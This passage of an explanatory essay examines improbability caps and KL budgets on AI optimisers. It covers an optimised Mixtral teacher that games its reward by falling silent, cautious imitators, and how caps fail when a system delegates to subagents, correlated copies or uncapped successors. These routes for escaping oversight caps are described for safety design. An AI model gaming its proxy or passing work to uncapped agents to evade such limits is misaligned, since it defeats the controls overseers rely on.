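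Nearly all the divergence came at the start. Mixtral gives a teacher's first empty line a low probability, but after several it predicts another, so continuing adds almost no divergence. The agents limited to 10 nats used most of that on the same switch and succeeded only partly. They couldn't guarantee empty replies or change the spacing within the limit.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, another language model, then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the agent with the larger budget, counting the unmodified model's budget as zero.

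| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against unmodified Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against unmodified Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The margins of error range from 2.2 to 5.1 percentage points, which implies about 300 comparisons in each row (own calculation). More optimisation made the teaching worse, even though every agent stayed within its budget.

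### Whether silence was an imitation error

The experiment measured the agent's divergence from Mixtral, not from the people the argument is about. Cohen and colleagues note that a budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was much further from real teachers than from the model of them.

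That is believable for classrooms, but Mixtral learned from text. Text collections may include damaged transcripts and forms with empty fields, where one blank line is good evidence that the next will be blank too. Some of the silence may have been an accurate imitation of these documents rather than of a teacher. Cohen and colleagues didn't count blank exchanges in the training data, so the experiment can't distinguish this explanation from theirs. The result is equally bad for a designer under either explanation, because the baseline gives too much probability to something no trusted teacher would do.

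The experiment also leaves one step of the theoretical argument untested. The theorem relies on high-scoring policies being simple because "find whatever scores highest" is a short instruction. Silence probably did earn the highest reward available, but it is simple for an unrelated reason, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. They did show that an optimiser can push an imitator into a simple pattern and stay there while adding little to the improbability that the cap limits.

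Mixtral and GPT-3.5 Turbo are several generations old by late 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. A better imitator might give silence a much lower probability at the start. A better optimiser might find patterns that these agents missed, since Cohen and colleagues trained only one layer to adjust Mixtral's output. They consider both the imitator and the training too weak to test the full theory.

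### A total budget or a budget per token

Cohen and colleagues also retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens without changing the total budget. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the same divergence was spread over twice the length. The agent had already used the divergence needed to switch to empty replies, so the extra length only gave it more time to be silent.

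Ten nats over 256 tokens and 20 nats over 512 tokens both average 0.039 nats per token, but the agent with 20 nats was silent more of the time. The per-token average doesn't show this difference, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to track the total.

The difference matters more for long-running agents. At 0.04 nats per token, 100,000 tokens allow 4,000 nats. By the theorem's arithmetic, that would allow a twin with about 720 extra bytes of program, which could be enough for a simple search procedure (own calculation). The objection that *d* is too large for a 20-nat budget doesn't apply here.

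### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed repair, from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), changes the imitator and keeps the budget. The new imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any credible model of the person assigns it, instead of averaging over the models. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person to choose.

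Suppose two models of the bookkeeper are equally credible (own calculation).

| Action | Model A | Model B | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a known supplier | 70% | 60% | 65% | 60% |
| Hold the invoice for checking | 30% | 39% | 34.5% | 30% |
| Pay an unknown supplier | 0% | 1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Ask the bookkeeper | – | – | – | 10% |

An optimiser could raise the 0.5% probability in the average to 5% under a ratio cap of 10, but it could not raise a probability of zero under any finite cap.

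The imitator ranks models by weight and treats a model as credible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it. A smaller α keeps more models and makes the imitator more cautious. If α is less than δ times the true model's starting weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the imitator never drops the true model.

As long as it does, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so

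KL(π ‖ cautious imitator) ≥ KL(π ‖ person).

Any agent whose budget keeps it within *b* nats of the cautious imitator is therefore also within *b* nats of the person. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

When the first invoice in a new currency arrives, the original program predicts normal bookkeeping and its twin predicts a search for the highest score. If both are credible and they don't agree on any action, every minimum is zero and the imitator has to ask the bookkeeper. The bookkeeper's answer is then evidence against the twin.

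The same reasoning works for a ratio cap, since *k* times the cautious probability is at most *k* times the person's (own calculation). That combination would also keep rare disasters rare, which a KL budget doesn't do even with a perfect imitator.

### The price in questions

An agent that never asks uses up its budget just by filling the gap between the minimums' total and 100%. In the bookkeeping example the minimums add up to 90%, so an agent that always chooses for itself diverges by at least −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats, per choice. A total budget of 20 nats would last for at most about 189 choices (own calculation). The optimiser must therefore also be allowed to stop and ask.

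Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested their imitator, without an optimiser, on an invented travel agency. An employee recommends restaurants to three clients, who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million models of the employee. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked her for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. In five-eighths of the steps, no client needed a recommendation, so the imitator asked for help with about 4% of the recommendations (own calculation).

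They also prove that the chance of asking fades over time, because the sum of its cubes has a finite expected value. The limit on that sum is

(number of possible actions) · α⁻³ · (24/*w* + 12),

where *w* is the true model's starting weight. For the travel agency, assuming equal starting weights, this comes to about 2 × 10⁵⁰ (own calculation). The proof is thus no guide to how many questions a real system would ask, and the small number in the test is only evidence about a very tidy problem.

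Their theorem that an event sufficiently unlikely under the person stays unlikely under the imitator is similarly loose. With the travel agency's numbers, it gives a limit below 1 only if the event's probability under the person is below about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹) (own calculation). The comparison of divergences doesn't have this weakness, since it involves no such constants, but it requires the true model to be on the list.

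A forum discussion of the paper, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, examines whether the number of questions must be so large. One commenter constructs a difficult case with *N* models, only one of them correct. On most decisions, a single wrong model disagrees with all the others. On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the wrong models recommend the same catastrophe and only the correct one disagrees. Because the lone dissenter could be the correct model on any decision, the imitator has to ask on all *N*. If the correct model started with a weight of one in a trillion, the imitator could have to ask a trillion questions.

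One of the paper's authors accepts the example but finds it unrealistic. Real observations usually contradict a large share of the wrong models at once, so each answer might halve the list, and a trillion models would need only about 40 halvings. The commenter worries about models that predict well on purpose until they get a chance to do harm, because ordinary observations wouldn't eliminate them. Another commenter sketches a method whose questions depend on the ratio of such models' total weight to the correct model's weight. The first commenter thinks this ratio could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more, but neither side has a way to measure it.

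### Why nobody can build it yet

The cautious imitator needs a list of every credible model of a person, and no known method can produce such a list for a system as complex as a language model. The guarantee also assumes that one of the listed models is exactly right. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit that a real model will always differ somewhat from the person and leave approximate models to later work.

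An obvious approximation is to train several language models and take the lowest probability. Cohen and colleagues call this a possible step forward, but are reluctant to endorse it where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities. In the silent teacher example, if all the models learned from similar text, they may all expect more blank lines after the first few, so even the lowest probability would be high.

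Yoshua Bengio, a co-author, discusses the same difficulty in a related proposal, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, which would reject an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts that it causes major harm. Including a wrong hypothesis only makes the system too cautious, but leaving out a correct one can make it confidently wrong. Sampling more hypotheses from the same network won't reveal the omission, because the network almost never produces the missing one. Bengio suggests searching for hypotheses with a second, more exploratory model, and making sure that the system considers every theory people have already written down, so that it could miss only theories that people had also missed.

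*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents an algorithm that developers can run today. It combines several models and either produces an output or abstains, and its risk is competitive with that of the safest models in the group. The intuition comes from taking the median of the probabilities that the models give each output. If one of five models gives a disastrous output a 50% chance and the other four give it one in a billion, the average is 10% but the median is one in a billion (own calculation). The method requires the safe models to overlap in what they produce, and it does not protect against an error they all share.

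*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) replaces the list of models with a measure of familiarity. Its agent asks a mentor whenever the current state is far from the relevant states it has asked about before. The agent is meant to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor over its whole life, which is demanding because the risk accumulates. Even a 0.1% risk at each of 1,000 steps leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe (own calculation). The difficulty is then in measuring distance, since a fraudulent invoice may differ from a genuine one by a single digit in the account number.

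### Caution in the reward instead

Other proposals leave the baseline alone and make the optimiser pessimistic about its score. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) adjusts a reward model so that it underestimates answers it can't judge reliably. With the ordinary reward model, training worked much better with a KL penalty than without one. With the pessimistic model, training worked better without the penalty, and the best policy ended up far from its starting point. This is good evidence that moving far from the baseline isn't always reward hacking. But the comparison used win rates, which would hardly change if one answer in a million were disastrous.

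*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents in general environments. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent thinks it could also receive a large negative reward, −*L*. After a long run of high rewards, it becomes averse to novel schemes. For example, suppose it reliably earns 0.9, a new scheme could earn it 1, and *L* is 1,000. The scheme is worth trying only if the agent puts the chance of the large loss below about one in 10,000 (own calculation). Open-mindedness about new situations makes this agent more careful, although it is what the optimiser could exploit in Cohen and colleagues' theorem.

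A more drastic option is to use the imitator without an optimiser, which gives up whatever the optimiser would have added. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction, and reject all of them. Their conclusion is compatible with the theorem, in which the harmful behaviour has only a tiny probability until an optimiser seeks it out.

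*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, from the AI safety organisation LawZero, argues that a model trained to imitate what people write will plausibly imitate human drives too, and so pursue goals that its designers never specified. A cautious imitator wouldn't remove that risk, because it is only guaranteed to stay close to the person. If the bookkeeper would sometimes hide a mistake to keep her job, an agent within its budget may hide mistakes too.

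## Work handed to people or to other agents

A system can stay within its cap in everything it does and leave the harmful part to someone else. A bookkeeping agent could email a contractor instead of paying an invoice itself, and a coding agent could start ten more coding agents. A ratio cap still works when a system delegates if the cap covers the complete output and everyone responds to each output just as they would if the trusted source had produced it.

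### What delegation leaves intact

Let *R*(*x* | *a*) be the chance that result *x* follows output *a*. The result can be as remote as you like, such as a contractor hiring a subcontractor who poisons a river. If *R* is the same whoever produced the output, then

*p*(*x*) = Σ *p*(*a*) · *R*(*x* | *a*) ≤ Σ (*b*(*a*)/*q*) · *R*(*x* | *a*) = *b*(*x*)/*q*,

summed over all outputs *a*. So no result can become more than 1/*q* times likelier than under the baseline.

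Suppose emails from a firm's purchasing managers lead to a poisoned river once in every 10,000 orders. If a quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 writes the emails instead, this happens at most once in every 1,000 orders, however clever or dishonest the contractors are. The designers get this limit without knowing which emails are dangerous or why, and without the forecasts that a direct cap on outcomes requires.

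The argument also covers conversations. The probability of a whole exchange is the product of the probabilities of the system's messages and of the replies. The reply probabilities cancel when we divide by the baseline's probability for the same exchange, so only the system's messages affect the ratio. A KL budget also extends to conversations, because fixed responses can't increase a divergence, but it is still lenient towards rare disasters.

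### Ten subagents with a cap of ten

A subagent is a system that an agent creates, starts or instructs, and that then makes its own choices. If each subagent gets a separate cap, no cap covers the group's combined output.

Suppose a bank pays out a loan only after the application passes ten separate checks. A trusted clerk would pass a particular fraudulent application one time in ten at each check, so ten clerks working independently would all pass it once in ten billion times. Now suppose a system gives the checks to ten subagents, each a quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 whose proxy is the number of loans paid out. Passing the application ranks highest on this proxy and fills the top tenth of the baseline, so every subagent always passes it. Each subagent stays within a ratio cap of 10, but the fraudulent loan is 10¹⁰ times as likely to be paid out (own calculation).

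The factors multiply across subagents just as they did across days with the daily greetings, and they keep multiplying when subagents start their own subagents. If each of the ten subagents starts ten more, there are 111 systems including the first. With a fresh cap of ten for each system, the joint factor can reach 10¹¹¹.

As with repeated steps, fresh caps are much less of a problem when each mistake causes harm separately. If every wrongly passed check cost the bank £1,000 by itself, the average loss from ten subagents would be at most ten times that from ten clerks.

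### Copies that draw the same number

Separate caps can fail even when each one keeps the harmful action unlikely. Suppose ten copies of a system each take a harmful action 1% of the time, while people, the trusted source, each take it 0.1% of the time. Disaster follows only if all ten take the action at once. If the copies draw random numbers independently, disaster happens once in 10²⁰ times, but if they all use the same random number, it happens 1% of the time. Ten people acting independently would cause it once in 10³⁰ times (own calculation).

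Inspecting any one copy would not reveal a problem, because each copy takes the action 1% of the time whether or not the copies' choices are correlated. The choices can be correlated without deliberate coordination, since identical programs with the same input and random seed give the same output. More capable agents could also coordinate by exchanging messages or predicting one another.

The remedy is to judge each copy's choice given what the other copies have already done. Once the first copy has taken the harmful action, the shared random number makes the second copy certain to take it too, so the second copy's ratio is 1,000, which exceeds the cap. But this requires someone to know which systems belong to the group and track what they have all done.

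*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) describes two systems that combine on purpose. It restricts an AI with a penalty rather than an improbability cap. The AI maximises *u* − μ*R*, where *u* is its score on the task, *R* measures how different the world is from one in which nobody switched the AI on, and μ is the weight given to that difference. Such an AI wouldn't deflect an asteroid heading for the Earth, because that would change the world enormously.

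One proposal uses two AIs, Alice and Bob, to aim a laser. Alice calculates the horizontal coordinate and Bob calculates the vertical one. Each considers only the case where the other is switched off. In that case the laser would miss, so its own answer would have very little effect. Both give the right answer, and the laser hits. If each coordinate had 1,000 possible values, random aiming would hit one time in a million, and getting one coordinate right would raise that to one in 1,000 (own calculation).

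Armstrong and Levinstein offer this as a way to get useful work out of very cautious systems, and argue that neither AI could slip in anything dangerous. They also warn that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large impact together. They propose making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, which they describe as a patch for one issue, not a proof that no others remain. Indifference removes a motive for coordinating. But Alice and Bob are indifferent in much this way, and their outputs still combine because somebody has connected both to the same laser.

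The arrangement also fails if the AIs are robots that can see each other. Each must then act as if the other were switched off while watching it move, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect the robots' behaviour to become undefined.

### Who sent the message

The fixed-response argument fails if people treat a message differently because an AI sent it. Suppose one in 100 of a bank analyst's notes recommends selling another bank's shares, and one in 10,000 of those "sell" notes sets off a panic. The analyst then causes a panic with one note in a million. Now suppose an AI with a famous track record takes over, and half of its "sell" notes set off a panic. Even if the AI copied the analyst's habits exactly, it would cause a panic with one note in 200. With *q* = 0.1, which lets the AI write "sell" notes up to ten times as often as the analyst, the figure could reach one in 20, or 50,000 times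 the analyst's rate (own calculation).

Armstrong and Levinstein raise a more general version of this problem. People might report and discuss the mere fact that an AI has done something, and this might affect economic policy or the future development of AI. In that case, every visible action has a large effect, so there may be no setting of their penalty that permits any useful action.

They suggest hiding whether the AI is on. They would put it in a sealed box with something else that could write a sensible message, such as a person or a chatbot, which answers if the AI is off. A message from the box is then no longer evidence that the AI wrote it. This restores the fixed response, but the recipients no longer know who they are dealing with. The secret also gets harder to keep as the advice gets better, because people will start to trust the box more than they would trust any person.

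Designers could instead send the analyst's notes out under the AI's name and measure what happens, so that the baseline includes people's reactions to the AI. This would reflect the risk more accurately, but it would mislead clients about who wrote the notes. The measurement would also go out of date as the AI's reputation changed.

### A few words and a large effect

An improbability cap limits how unusual a message can be, but a very ordinary message can have enormous effects. For example, "yes" is a common answer, even to a question about opening a dam. The recipient supplies the money, equipment and authority, so the size of the effect depends little on the length of the message.

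A ratio cap also restricts short messages less than long ones. If the baseline spreads its probability evenly over all 1,024 ten-bit messages, a cap of 1,024 lets the system send any one of them with certainty. With an equally even baseline over 1,000-bit messages, the same cap leaves any particular message almost impossible (own calculation). So a cap has to be strict to restrict a system that only has to name a valve, a supplier or a share.

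Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that recommends one of 1,000 stocks. If the AI is off, a random choice replaces its recommendation. A random choice would pick the best performer one time in 1,000, and the AI makes that success much more likely. They call the AI a "probability pump" because it moves people towards an outcome that might have happened anyway.

Their penalty would normally forbid this, so they compare the world with one in which the random choice also performed best and its success was announced. In a simpler version, they compare it with a world in which a random system happened to send exactly the same message. Both versions exempt the content of the message from the penalty, but not any influence the AI has on the world by other routes. They acknowledge that the message can still be very dangerous.

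Designers could apply the impact penalty to everything except the message and restrict the message with a ratio cap. With 1,000 stocks and a cap of ten, however, the system could name the best one at most 1% of the time, which is too rarely to be much use as a financial adviser.

### When calling for help is routine

MIRI hoped that a quantiliser would seldom hand its decisions to a maximiser, because trusted people seldom do. But in many offices, people start automated agents all day. The fixed-response argument still applies if those agents behave as they did when the designers measured the baseline, but software changes while the command that starts it stays the same.

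Suppose a firm's programmers use another company's coding agent for one task in ten, and one use in 1,000 does serious harm, so the agent does serious harm in one task in 10,000. The company then releases an upgraded agent that does serious harm in one use out of 20. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 may use it for every task, which means serious harm in 5% of tasks, or 500 times the recorded rate. The cap still holds relative to the programmers' current behaviour. If they kept using the agent for one task in ten, they would now do serious harm in 0.5% of tasks, and 5% is ten times that (own calculation). The designers' mistake was relying on old records. The same problem arises with a specialist who has acquired much better tools since the firm last hired her.

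The recipient may also search much harder than the people who used to get the same instruction. Suppose managers tell a human assistant "find the most profitable plan and carry it out" in 2% of their messages, and the assistant compares about ten plans. If one plan in a million is disastrous but looks the most profitable, the assistant finds such a plan about once in 100,000 times. An AI assistant that compares a million random plans finds one 63% of the time. With *q* = 0.1, the system may give the instruction in up to 20% of its messages, so about 13% of all its messages could end in disaster, compared with one in five million of the managers' messages (own calculation). The cap applies only to the wording of the instruction, and does not cover the roughly 20 bits of selection added by the recipient's million comparisons.

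Demski and Garrabrant argue that much practical optimisation works by finding something that can search for a solution, rather than by finding the solution directly. A problem too large to solve directly has to be split up, and each part needs a narrower goal than the whole. In their example, a house-building agent starts a subagent whose only goal is good stairs. It might propose excellent stairs that ruin the house. Giving the subagent the entire goal would avoid this, but the builder would then have a second house-builder to manage and would have saved no work.

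They also point out that it is hard to ask a subagent to do something without in effect asking it to convince you that it has done it. The designers' goal can get lost between them and the first system, and again between that system and whatever it starts.

### Successors that drop the cap

A system that writes software may one day write its own replacement. Demski and Garrabrant see no special reason for a quantiliser to build other quantilisers, or to remain one as it improves itself. They say quantilisation doesn't seem likely to "tile", or be passed on from each generation to the next, but they don't prove this.

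Ranking by the proxy strengthens the doubt. A successor that maximises the proxy will score higher than one that picks at random from the top tenth, so a quantiliser will tend to rank the uncapped successor first. If programmers who build such successors left out the cap one time in ten, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 would leave it out every time. If they left it out one time in a million, the quantiliser would do so at most one time in 100,000 (own calculation), but a single uncapped successor is enough to end the protection.

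The same question arises for the penalty on impact. Armstrong and Levinstein mention the argument that an AI committed to low impact would also want its future copies to have a low impact, but they don't find it fully reassuring. The AI calculates the penalty with its own forecasts, so a change to its forecasting could change what counts as an impact. They also regard such goals as generally unstable, because an agent that can rewrite them will tend to do so.

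A subagent might instead inherit the restriction as a concept. Suppose Alice works out what "low impact" means while assuming that Bob is off, then writes a subagent that applies the concept in the real world, where Bob is on. The rule "do nothing if Bob is off and start a nuclear war if Bob is on" fits everything Alice considered. It looks absurdly artificial to a person, but Armstrong and Levinstein know of no easy way to exclude rules like it.

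### A budget that descendants share

The loan example goes wrong because each subagent gets a fresh cap, so the natural fix is to make subagents draw on the system's own cap. If ten subagents share a ratio cap of 10 equally, each gets the tenth root of 10, or about 1.26. The product of their ratios then can't exceed 10, as long as each ratio is calculated given what the other subagents have done. The table shows how much room this leaves (own calculation).

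| Subagents sharing a cap of 10 | Cap for each | *q* for each | Average percentile of each choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 95th |
| 2 | 3.16 | 0.32 | 84th |
| 10 | 1.26 | 0.79 | 60th |
| 100 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 51st |

A hundred subagents can do little more than copy the baseline. The first system could give most of the cap to the few subagents whose choices matter most, if it could identify them.

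The forum post *Risk Contracts* proposes a different kind of budget, modelled on tradable permits for carbon emissions. The holder starts with a total allowed chance of destroying the world, for instance 5 in a trillion, and subtracts the estimated risk of everything it does. When it creates another agent, it must first subtract the chance that the new agent will break the terms, and then give that agent part of the budget. A breach of the terms counts as being as bad as the end of the world.

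That last rule is the most useful part of the proposal because it supplies the reason that Demski and Garrabrant found missing. A system can't keep to its budget and also create a successor that would ignore its own budget.

The post also estimates how much safety work this would take. Suppose each agent creates one successor, allots half its risk budget to the chance that the successor goes wrong, and passes on the other half. If one unit of safety work halves that chance, each generation needs one more unit than the last, and the total grows with the square of the number of generations. A successor that would otherwise go wrong half the time needs 38 units of work in the first generation and 137 in the hundredth (own calculation). That seems manageable, but it assumes that every unit halves the risk, even down to a few in a trillion and below. A one-in-a-million chance of a flaw that all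 the safety work missed would be 200,000 times the original budget.

Commenters raised several objections to the proposal, the most serious about measuring risk. One thought it very hard to estimate such tiny chances, especially in a conflict, where it may be unclear whether a threat makes disaster more or less likely. The post's author replied that upper limits are enough, and that rocket engineers already use such calculations to decide how many spare components to fit. Another commenter cited Long-Term Capital Management, an investment fund that collapsed although its models had estimated its risk as very low. People who trust a risk model tend to shift from the risks it covers to risks it leaves out.

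I think the fund is a better comparison than the rocket, because we can't repeatedly test the end of the world the way engineers test a component until it breaks.

Another objection was that some person or system has to choose the size of the first budget without having been handed one. The author suggested giving 10⁻¹⁵ to each person alive in 2016, which adds up to roughly 7 in a million in total (own calculation). The commenter asked where that number came from, and why an agent would stick to a budget it had no other reason to accept. The author answered that designers would have to build agents that stick to it, which is the hard part.

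The same commenter thought the arithmetic was wrong. Playing Russian roulette seven times uses up seven sixths of a budget if each pull counts separately, but the chance of dying is only 72%. The author correctly replied that the difference is negligible for tiny risks. The commenter also argued that a budget should refill after each risk that people survive, because a danger that has passed can no longer do harm. That makes sense for one person deciding whether to drive to the cinema. As a rule for AI agents, it would bring back the fresh cap, since an agent could take the same small risk every day for as long as the world survived.

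### A theorem about agents that start other agents

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes subagents inherit values instead of a numerical budget. In each round of a formal game, an assistant can propose an action and wait for a person's approval, act without waiting, or shut itself down. The available actions include starting a new agent.

The assistant receives five separate scores, for waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a safety violation. This is not an improbability cap, because it has no baseline of human behaviour, but a designer of caps faces the same problem of inheritance.

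The theorem for many rounds limits the chance that the assistant ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. Over *T* rounds,

chance of a failure ≤ ε · *C* · (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(*T*−1)).

Here ε combines the errors in the learned scores and in the assistant's planning, and *C* shrinks as the safety margins between the weights grow. The discount factor γ is the value of a reward next round relative to the same reward now.

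The theorem doesn't show that subagents will keep the safety values, because it defines the action of starting an agent so that the new one inherits them. This is a reasonable specification, since engineers could make the only command for starting agents copy the values each time, but it leaves open whether an agent could find another way to start one. The formula also counts only the first agent's failures. If each of ten subagents had a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one failed could be as high as 1% (own calculation).

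The discount factor is a bigger limitation. The theorem requires each safety margin to be larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights. Nayebi puts the highest workable γ at one third in the most favourable case, and suggests clipping the rewards above that. But the definitions imply that γ must be below one ninth, because the margin for the fourth score is at most the fourth weight, which is the smallest of the four safety weights and so less than a quarter of the sum. This limit applies even when the task reward is zero, so clipping the task reward doesn't help. With γ below one ninth, the sum in the formula is more than 400 million over ten rounds (own calculation). The limit on failures is therefore useful only if the errors are extremely small, and it covers only agents that discount future rewards heavily.

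Nayebi's paper also claims that people benefit overall, under two further assumptions. "Vigilance" means the overseer refuses every action that looks worse than shutting down, given what the overseer knows. "Caution" means shutting down at the start does no harm on average. Over many rounds, the guarantee applies only if the worst expected result of safe behaviour is as good as the best possible result and the errors are exactly zero (own calculation).

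If somebody can overwrite the inherited values, checking the descendants becomes much harder. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. The proof uses an agent that does something forbidden only if some other program eventually finishes running, and no general method can determine whether a program will finish. Engineers may still be able to check a particular agent that they designed to be easy to check. Nayebi also shows that any agent can feasibly be checked over a fixed number of steps, though it could pass the check and break the rules one step later.

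In the 2025 version, Nayebi calls the framework "implementable". In the February 2026 version, Nayebi describes it more fairly as a complete formal solution for this game, but not a ready-made one for current language models. That version also adds a penalty for changing the assistant's own values or getting someone else to change them, which would help with successors if the assistant could measure such changes reliably.

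Inherited budgets and inherited values apply only to agents that a system starts through the approved command, so they do not cover a contractor or another company's model that the system emails. Designers can still cap the email, but they then need to know how its recipients respond to an AI.
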